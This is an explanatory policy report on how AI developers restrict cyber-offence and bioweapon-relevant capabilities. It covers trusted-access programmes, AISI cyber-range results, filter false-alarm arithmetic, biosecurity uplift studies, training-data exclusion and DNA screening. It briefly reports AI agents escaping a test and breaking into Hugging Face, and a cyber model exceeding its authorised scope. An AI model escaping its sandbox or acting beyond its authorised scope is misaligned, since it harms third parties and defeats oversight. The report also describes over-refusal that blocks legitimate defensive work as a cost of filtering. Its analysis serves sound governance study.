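Restricting requests by topic is the easiest rule to enforce, but it hinders defenders the most. OpenAI screens cybersecurity-related requests to its general models and acknowledges that this screening "can also block legitimate defensive work".

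A stage rule is more precise, since most programmers never need a working exploit. Anthropic applies roughly this kind of rule to its public models. It says anyone may use them to find vulnerabilities in their own source code and patch known issues, but its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or exploit validation. Malware analysis is mostly defensive work, so even this narrower rule will sometimes block defenders.

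A rule about which systems may be targeted comes closest to capturing what makes an attack wrong, which is the lack of permission. OpenAI limits its programme for security professionals to systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. It also trained GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model released in November 2026, to stay within the scope a researcher sets. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the model went outside that scope in 0.07% of graded runs without deployment safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI had good reason to work on this, because in July its own agents had escaped from a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. This training helps keep the model within its instructions, but it doesn't stop a customer who lies about owning the target.

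Requiring human approval would slow an attacker who wants to hit thousands of companies at once. It would also slow defenders, who have to protect all of their systems while an attacker needs only one way in. OpenAI has so far encouraged rather than required security customers who use its coding agent to choose a mode that reviews actions needing elevated permissions before they run.

Checking the user serves largely as a substitute for checking the target. A developer cannot easily confirm that a customer has permission to test a particular bank, but it can confirm before the work begins that the customer is an established testing firm, which would lose its business if it attacked a bank without permission.

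### How far models get without human help

The UK's AISI runs its simulated attacks on networks called cyber ranges, which the model has to work through by itself. AISI published results from three of these ranges in 2026.

| Range | Task | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts in April, 6 of 10 for a newer version in May. GPT-5.5: 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
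| Cooling Tower | 7-step attack on an industrial control system | None in April; 3 of 10 for the newer Mythos Preview in May |
| Zero Energy | Take over the research section of a hardened company network with no planted route | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps of The Last Ones as falling into nine milestones, from reconnaissance through credential theft and movement between machines to the removal of data from a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly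 defended systems once someone had given it access to the network.

The improvement in May came from a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that estimates of frontier ability can shift without a new model release. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. AISI later reported three of ten, a difference too small to mean much.

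AISI also runs shorter tasks, for which it has human completion times. In February it estimated that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and both models completed nearly all of them, so AISI could no longer use these tests to measure the models' limits.

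AISI published Zero Energy, its attempt at a harder cyber range, on 1 December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The models had a connection to the network but no login. AISI told them only their objective, which was to recover the main administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) in the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

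AISI turned off the models' safeguards for the test. No security team was watching the network, one of Windows' main protections for stored credentials was off, and the software lacked the latest patches. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines before reaching protected services, but a misconfigured router let them skip that step. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

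These runs were authorised security tests. If a criminal used the same model and setup against a real company, the record of commands could look much the same, and the main difference would be who owned the network.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models' cyber capability into levels. The 2025 version rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

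A model can also reach Critical in either of two ways. The first is to develop working exploits of every severity for zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the model must do this independently and against hardened real-world systems. The second, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". Compared with High, Critical requires the model to attack better-defended targets and work out more of the attack itself.

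OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and, in September 2026, rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, offers some outside support for the distinction. It reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but it doesn't establish exactly where Critical begins.

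Both levels describe what a model can do to a defended system, and a penetration tester would want all of those capabilities. So a developer can't use a rating to decide which requests to refuse. The rating mainly indicates how careful the developer has to be about who makes those requests. OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and released it to a small group of security customers.

### Why most of a filter's alarms are false

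In an invented example, a developer receives one million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter sounds good because it catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest.

The filter catches 95 of the 100 malicious requests. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate ones, which is 9,999. Only about 0.94% of the flagged requests are therefore malicious (95 ÷ 10,094).

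Catching more attacks would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. Even if the filter caught all 100, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct, because there are so many legitimate requests to flag by mistake. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to almost 9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 legitimate requests.

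The average also obscures how unevenly false alarms are spread across users. A recipe request will almost never set off a cyber filter. If all 9,999 false alarms fell on 50,000 requests from security workers, the filter would block one in five of them. That is closer to defenders' complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders experienced high refusal rates across frontier models.

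A developer might still accept a filter like this if a missed attack could shut down a power grid and a false alarm delays an engineer by ten minutes. Instead of refusing flagged requests, it can also send them to a weaker model or a human reviewer. Human review gets expensive, though, since the 10,094 flags in the example would take about 840 hours at five minutes each. Looking at an account's activity over time should work better than judging single requests, because a long attack leaves many traces, but the developer then has to keep records of what its customers do.

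### Trusted access

Trusted access means giving a restricted capability only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Suppose the developer in the example verifies the people behind nine-tenths of the wrongly flagged requests and stops filtering their requests. False alarms fall to about 1,000, and nearly 9% of flags are now correct. The filter still catches 95 attacks if no attacker passes the check. If the people behind ten of the malicious requests passed, the filter would catch nine or ten fewer.

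Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to a list of invited organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Such a list avoids much of the filtering problem because the developer knows everyone on it, but it favours organisations the developer has already heard of. Other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

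In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argued against both releasing such capabilities without restriction and limiting them to a few selected organisations. Anthropic has since moved some way towards that position. On 6 October 2026 it opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program to applications. Rediff reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, later called Glasswing an "initial effort" and the verification programme a better approach.

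The programme has three tiers. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised penetration testing, and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access, with up to 25 users, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into this top tier and reviews new applicants to it with the US government. The tiers combine a user rule with a stage rule. The programme also has a target rule, under which approval covers work on the customer's own systems and testing for clients needs a separate application.

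Applicants for Defense Access prove their identity and describe their work, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access has to show professional standing, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Smaller firms without these can apply if they have been registered for a year, employ two certified testers and supply further evidence, such as a client reference. Anthropic also requires background checks and tight control of logins for this tier, to guard against a dishonest employee or a stolen account. In-house teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, though Anthropic still has to rely heavily on the applicant's word for this.

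After approval, the company retains customers' data to check for misuse, and by default people review what the automated systems flag. Organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption when they use the programme for internal work. The exemption is understandable for a bank with confidential code, but it removes some of the evidence that monitoring depends on.

OpenAI started with wider access. In April 2026, when about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, OpenAI was adding tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme that gave more capable models to users who passed stronger verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue gives defenders a general model without the usual outer filters, for tasks such as code review and incident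 response. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing.

Removing the outer filters barely changes how often GPT-5.6 Sol complies with advanced offensive requests. OpenAI tested its models on requests for exploit chains, ways around logins and similar work. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, because the model itself still refuses. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, complied with 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, complied with only 57.3%, and researchers had complained about the refusals. The test covers advanced offensive work, so it doesn't measure how well Blue serves ordinary defenders. The results show that, in practice, OpenAI's restriction on this work falls between Blue and Red, and that OpenAI applies it by choosing which model a customer gets.

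GPT-6 Cyber became available in Daybreak Red on 5 November, initially to select customers. OpenAI monitors cyber tasks and checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. By default, it accepts API requests only from approved networks. It also limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure, even from customers who have passed its checks.

### What only the vendor has measured

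OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, and helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux's kernel, the core of the operating system, 588 of which were previously unknown. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. International Business Times notes that independent verification is limited. Accounts also differ on whether all the flaws have been fixed. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) describes 304 critical findings disclosed to maintainers with candidate patches and other fixes in progress, whereas The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a report that the owners had patched everything.

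Mozilla and the Linux maintainers can confirm whether a reported flaw is real. The compliance and out-of-bounds rates are harder to check, because OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and graded its own models. AISI's Zero Energy results give independent evidence that the underlying Astra models are highly capable, but AISI switched the safeguards off, so those results don't show whether the safeguards or the vetting work. To judge trusted access, an outsider would need to know how often approved customers misuse it and how often honest applicants fail to get in, and none of these figures measures either rate.

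### Who is left out

People without a paid account can't apply to Anthropic's programme, and independent researchers can't get beyond Defense Access, however skilled they are. Anthropic may also turn down an organisation if the law in the country where it operates could compel it to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These rules all have plausible security reasons, but they also exclude some people who defend real systems, and a defender excluded because of their country's laws can do little about it.

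Small organisations may have nobody to use the model or act on what it finds. After Glasswing's expansion, a researcher told IT Brew that it was still a "huge, open question" how much the project would help people with fewer resources. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services that are short of money, which should help with the price but less with the shortage of staff.

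Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block work their tier allows. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with no guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. Daybreak Red would remove most of those limits for researchers who qualify.

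## Can bioweapon design be separated from ordinary biology?

In security work, the owner's permission separates a test from an attack, but biology has no equivalent. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may grow the same virus by the same methods. They differ mainly in intent, which a model can't observe.

Unlike an exploit, which can do harm as soon as someone runs it, a biological design has to be made in a laboratory first. Restrictions can therefore apply to the laboratory work as well as to the model.

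### Know-how and design

Chatbots and biological design tools create different risks, as Sandbrink argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). A chatbot can explain published methods and help work out why an experiment failed. A design tool proposes new sequences, such as one for a protein that binds to a chosen target. Sandbrink expects chatbots mainly to increase the number of people who could make a known weapon, and design tools mainly to increase the harm that an already skilled group could do.

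Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons. Its lead researcher had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant protocols, but he failed. Sandbrink thinks he most likely lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill and small details that written protocols leave out. A chatbot good at troubleshooting might supply some of that knowledge.

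Some biologists think natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and harming their hosts severely, and Sandbrink worries that future design tools could overcome it. He also worries that these tools could make biological weapons more predictable and so more attractive to governments. Major powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention partly because they had little use for the weapons, and more predictable weapons would weaken that reason.

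These were projections, since the tools of 2023 could design only proteins with fairly simple functions. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked in the laboratory. These viruses have tiny genomes and don't infect people, so designing them is a long way from designing a human pathogen.

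Restrictions that suit chatbots largely won't work for design tools, because different people build and use them. A few wealthy companies train the most capable chatbots and run them on their own servers, where they can check customers and refuse requests. The less skilled people these companies most want to stop are also the least able to get around such controls. Many academic groups build design tools, usually with small budgets, and publish them for anyone to download. A biologist can run such a tool on a university computer, where no company can refuse the request. Skilled users also often have a legitimate reason to have the tool. To stop misuse by skilled users, Sandbrink puts more hope in intelligence and police work, because developing a new pathogen would take repeated rounds of design and testing that leave traces.

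Controls on design tools would miss much of the risk from chatbots. Someone trying to make a known agent doesn't need a new sequence, so removing dangerous data from a protein model's training set wouldn't affect them.

The two kinds of tool are also starting to merge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that agents built on language models outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. Limits on a general model could therefore stop novices from doing some design work, but they would do little to stop an expert who can run the design tool without help.

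### A treaty that forbids purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It does not list banned organisms. A vaccine laboratory may keep a small culture of anthrax, but a government would struggle to justify tonnes of it.

A test based on purpose covers agents that nobody has made yet. If a design tool generates a design for a new toxin next year, the convention already forbids making it as a weapon. Lists of agents go out of date much faster. Sandbrink warns that design tools could produce agents that work like known ones but match nothing on an export-control list.

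The drawback is that judging someone's justification requires knowing a lot about their work. Peaceful purposes include defence against biological weapons, and defensive research may involve handling the agents themselves. The Soviet Union disguised its bioweapons programme as civilian medicine for years.

The convention binds states, so an AI developer would have to adopt the test voluntarily, and the developer would have much less evidence than an inspector. It can usually tell the organism and the method from a conversation, but seldom the quantity. The user may offer no justification, or a false one. A question about increasing the yield of a virus could easily come from a vaccine manufacturer.

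Sandbrink suggests that AI laboratory assistants could verify users' identities and ask for proof that their experiment has passed a biosafety and biosecurity review. The developer would then rely on an institution that knows the laboratory and has already considered the purpose of the work. This seems the most practical way to apply the test, but it depends on how careful the reviewers are. Sandbrink acknowledges that it could also exclude researchers outside the main Western institutions.

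Anthropic combines a simpler rule based on topic with verification. The public gets Fable, whose classifiers screen biology requests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research can apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program for Mythos, the same underlying model with looser safeguards.

Anthropic has repeatedly narrowed what Fable's classifiers block. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further cut of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The classifiers still block most biology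 research tasks. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the requests it no longer blocks were probably harmless, but only Anthropic has the records to check this.

In September 2026 Anthropic judged purpose more directly. It blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) adds that the users included state-backed research groups. These people might well have passed a check on professional credentials. However, "could support" does not mean that anyone was building a weapon, and a defensive programme might produce similar requests.

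A developer can therefore apply a rough version of the purpose test by checking who its users are and monitoring what they do. It will sometimes misjudge them, and a scientist it wrongly blocks cannot appeal to an inspector or a court. Monitoring also works only while it is switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic left its classifiers off for contractors' exchanges with its models for 11 months. The company later downgraded its February assessment.

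### What happened when novices tried the laboratory work

The case for restricting chatbots assumes that good answers lead to successful experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off.

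Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a low-risk stand-in. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

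Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

So few people finished that the main comparison provides little information. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

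The researchers therefore decided, after seeing the data, to pool the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. Novices with AI were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as novices with the internet alone, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 14 would with AI, with an interval from 7 to 26. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with AI slightly reducing success or more than doubling it.

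The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific DNA sequences and reagents, and novices would have struggled to notice the errors. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

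Developers have since replaced all of these models. Newer ones may make fewer errors with sequences, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because an attacker could also use specialised tools. But the participants were given a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Higher test scores alone don't show that newer models would change the outcome. The participants could use models including OpenAI's o3, which had beaten most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than an internet-only group, but all the tasks were done on a computer.

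A November 2026 trial used newer models and also involved no laboratory work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how novices spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the new Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model offers material uplift, though it acknowledges a small sample and one significant outlier. That conclusion looks too strong, because measuring the uplift from either model would require a group without AI. Comparing the two models can show whether Beam is more dangerous than what people could already get. Nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models.

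### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which is mainly a matter of know-how. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. CB-2 is closer to design, though it also covers the judgement an expert uses to choose between ideas.

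Anthropic treats its Mythos models as having crossed the first threshold but not the second. This doesn't contradict the novice trial, since the models are newer and someone with a basic technical background may get more out of them than a beginner would. The second threshold has been harder to judge. When Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 in June 2026, it still thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It is hard to tell in a test whether a model is greatly helping an expert team or replacing an expert the team lacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. In September Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

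The latest system card, for Mythos 5.2 in November, again puts the model below CB-2. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the card's results from timed exercises in two scenarios, each with 16 participants. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

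These results suggest that the model speeds up reading and computation much more than it improves the plan. They are less informative about whether it could replace an expert, since at least some teams already had specialists. A more direct test would give the model to capable scientists from other fields and see whether they could match a team of specialists.

thezvi agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have changed it. The objection seems right. Schelling's focal points work because everyone can see where the line is, and here even a well-informed outsider can't tell how far away it is. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the decision for that model depended heavily on tests run with people. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had last introduced a new automated CB-2 test in May. Tests with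 expert participants are probably more realistic, but they are slow and small, while new models arrive every couple of months.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Company thresholds don't bind the academic groups that publish most biological design tools. Some of those groups have tried to restrict their models while building them. The best-known case is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025 after training it on more than 9 trillion letters of DNA. The model learned which sequences tend to occur in nature, so it can predict whether a mutation is likely to be harmful and can generate new DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The finished model performed poorly on those viruses, as the developers had hoped.

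Viruses are easier to exclude cleanly from a genome model's training data than from a chatbot's, which mentions them in many places. Genome databases label each sequence by organism, so the developers could remove a whole category of viruses and keep those that infect bacteria. The exclusion also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, who might have used it to anticipate how a human virus will mutate.

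Evo 2 has open weights, so anyone can download it and train it further. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) trained it on genomes of viruses that infect humans. The retrained model became better at predicting viral sequences it had never seen. It also gained a weak ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, although the new training data did not include that virus. It scored 0.6 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

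Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found that further training quickly restored some of the excluded knowledge, and that some signals useful for misuse were already present in the model before they retrained it. Evidently, a model can learn something about viruses by learning a great deal about DNA in general.

Neither study shows that someone could use a retrained model to build a pathogen. Retraining also takes skill and computing power, so excluding data from training probably still stops casual misuse. But skilled scientists are the people most likely to benefit from a design tool and also the most able to retrain it. Exclusion would work better for data that are not yet public, because anyone who wanted to restore the missing ability would first have to produce the data.

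Most developers have not tried even this. The research group Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological AI models in 2025 and found that only about 3% had any safeguards. Sandbrink noted in 2023 that all the leading protein design tools he discussed were open source. He would move the riskiest ones behind a login that verifies users, but many of their developers can't afford to run such a service. He therefore suggested a publicly funded platform where verified researchers could use them.

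### Checking orders for DNA

Someone who designs a new sequence on a computer usually orders the DNA from a company that makes it. Many of these companies check who the customer is and compare the sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If they find a match, an employee can ask what the customer wants the DNA for, request paperwork before shipping it, and refuse the order. This check works whichever model the customer used, even one with public weights.

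Screening programs look for similarity to known sequences, but design tools can produce proteins that do the same job with a quite different sequence. Researchers at Microsoft and their partners tested how serious this problem was in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), published in *Science*. They used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants, and found that four screening programs missed many of them.

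The researchers told the screening developers about the flaw and worked with them on a fix before publishing, much as security researchers do with software flaws. The updated programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team also restricted its most sensitive data to applicants who passed a review of their identity and purpose.

The researchers made none of the proteins. They used software to predict which ones would keep their function, so the 3% that got through may include many that would do nothing. The screening programs might also miss some working proteins that the predictions ranked low. The programs will need further repairs as design tools improve. Sandbrink had argued for screening that predicts what a sequence does, which would also be closer to the convention's purpose test than searching for resemblance to known agents.

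Better screening programs help only if gene synthesis companies use them. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but screening costs money and delays honest customers, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver faster.

Governments have so far relied mostly on guidance and funding conditions. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The requirement didn't apply to buyers using private money, but it gave suppliers a commercial reason to screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version.

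A general legal duty to screen would cover every customer. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require screening by gene synthesis companies in the United States. The European Commission had proposed screening duties in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Britain's 2024 guidance asks suppliers to screen but doesn't compel them.

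## Do developers keep their limits when competitors may not?

Competition tempts AI developers to drop their limits, much as it tempts gene synthesis companies to skip screening. A company that withholds a hacking model or blocks virology questions may lose customers to a rival that does neither. Whether it keeps its limit depends partly on how soon it would learn that a rival had dropped its own. Simple game theory can show how much that delay matters.

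### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose two developers observe the same limit, and each decides every month whether to keep it. While both keep it, each gets a value R per month. A developer that secretly breaks it gets more, T, per month until the other notices. The other then drops the limit too, and from then on each gets P per month, which is less than R. Each developer weights next month's value by d, a number between 0 and 1, relative to this month's.

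Keeping the limit forever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R ÷ (1 − d). If the other developer notices a breach after k months, the breaker gets T for k months and P for every month after that, which adds up to [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k] ÷ (1 − d). Restraint is at least as good as a breach when

d^k ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

The numerator is what a developer gains each month by cheating, and the denominator is how far its value falls once the other side responds.

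With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. If a breach takes one month to detect, any developer whose d is at least 0.5 does at least as well by keeping the limit as by breaking it. If detection takes three months, d has to be at least about 0.79, the cube root of 0.5. Slower detection alone would therefore change the choice of a developer with a d of 0.7. It would keep the limit if detection took one month, since restraint is worth 10 in total and a breach only 7.3, but break it if detection took three months, since a breach would then be worth 12.1.

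Some breaches of AI restrictions can be detected quickly, and others only very slowly. Anyone can see that a company has released a model, and testers can check within days whether it refuses to write exploits. Outsiders see much less of what a company trains or uses internally. For 11 months, Anthropic left its biology classifiers off for contractors. If a deliberate breach stayed hidden that long, d would have to be about 0.94. Low distinguishability, which also frustrates arms inspectors, lengthens the delay. Rivals should therefore find it easier to sustain limits on releasing a model than limits on building one.

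Fast progress in AI also makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a developer gives next month 98% of the weight of this one, but thinks there is a 20% chance each month that the limit will stop mattering because the capability has spread anyway. Its effective d is 0.98 × 0.8, or about 0.78, which is slightly too low to sustain restraint in the three-month case.

The calculation is incomplete. Even when restraint is worthwhile, mutual cheating is also stable, since a developer that expects its rival to cheat gains nothing by holding back alone. Each needs some reason to expect restraint from the other, such as a focal point. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A suspicious rival could easily have mistaken Mythos Preview's unplanned hacking skill for a deliberate breach, and with permanent retaliation, one such mistake ends the restraint for good. Real industries also have more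 than two companies, and some newcomers never accepted the limit.

The assumption about retaliation may be the least realistic. Retaliation with gas hurts the army that used gas first, but if a developer weakens its biology filters because a rival did, the added danger falls mostly on the public and the rival loses little. If the breakdown left the rival with 2.8 a month instead of 1, deterring it would require a d of about 0.91, even if the breach were discovered after one month.

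### What releases a company from its promise

Developers have begun to address competitors' behaviour in their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, has an appendix on its commitments related to competitors. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a clause about competitors. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, has no such clause.

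| Commitment | What the company promises | What releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | A footnote let it lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic now, when it leads | To delay a "highly capable" model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | It may stop delaying once "we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
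| Anthropic now, when rivals are careful | To match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary | It lacks "strong evidence that all competitors" with such models can make that argument |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | To have safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe risks | A rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nothing, since the signatories promise no limit on any capability |

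Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a similar public commitment. Version 3.0 removed the pledge in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

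Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others kept building AI with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

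Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. He asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. His worry seems fair, because restraint in the repeated game depends on what each side expects of the other, and Anthropic lowered those expectations before any rival had forced it to. In its defence, a pledge the company would have abandoned under pressure was never worth much, and rivals at least know what to expect from a written condition.

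The new conditions provide the least protection when several secretive companies are close in capability, which is when protection is most needed. Anthropic promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up, or strong evidence that every relevant rival is safe. In a close race between secretive companies, it will probably have neither. A single rival that can't or won't show that its model is safe rules out the second condition. So when a capability is hard to observe, cheating becomes more attractive, and an honest company is also released from its promise.

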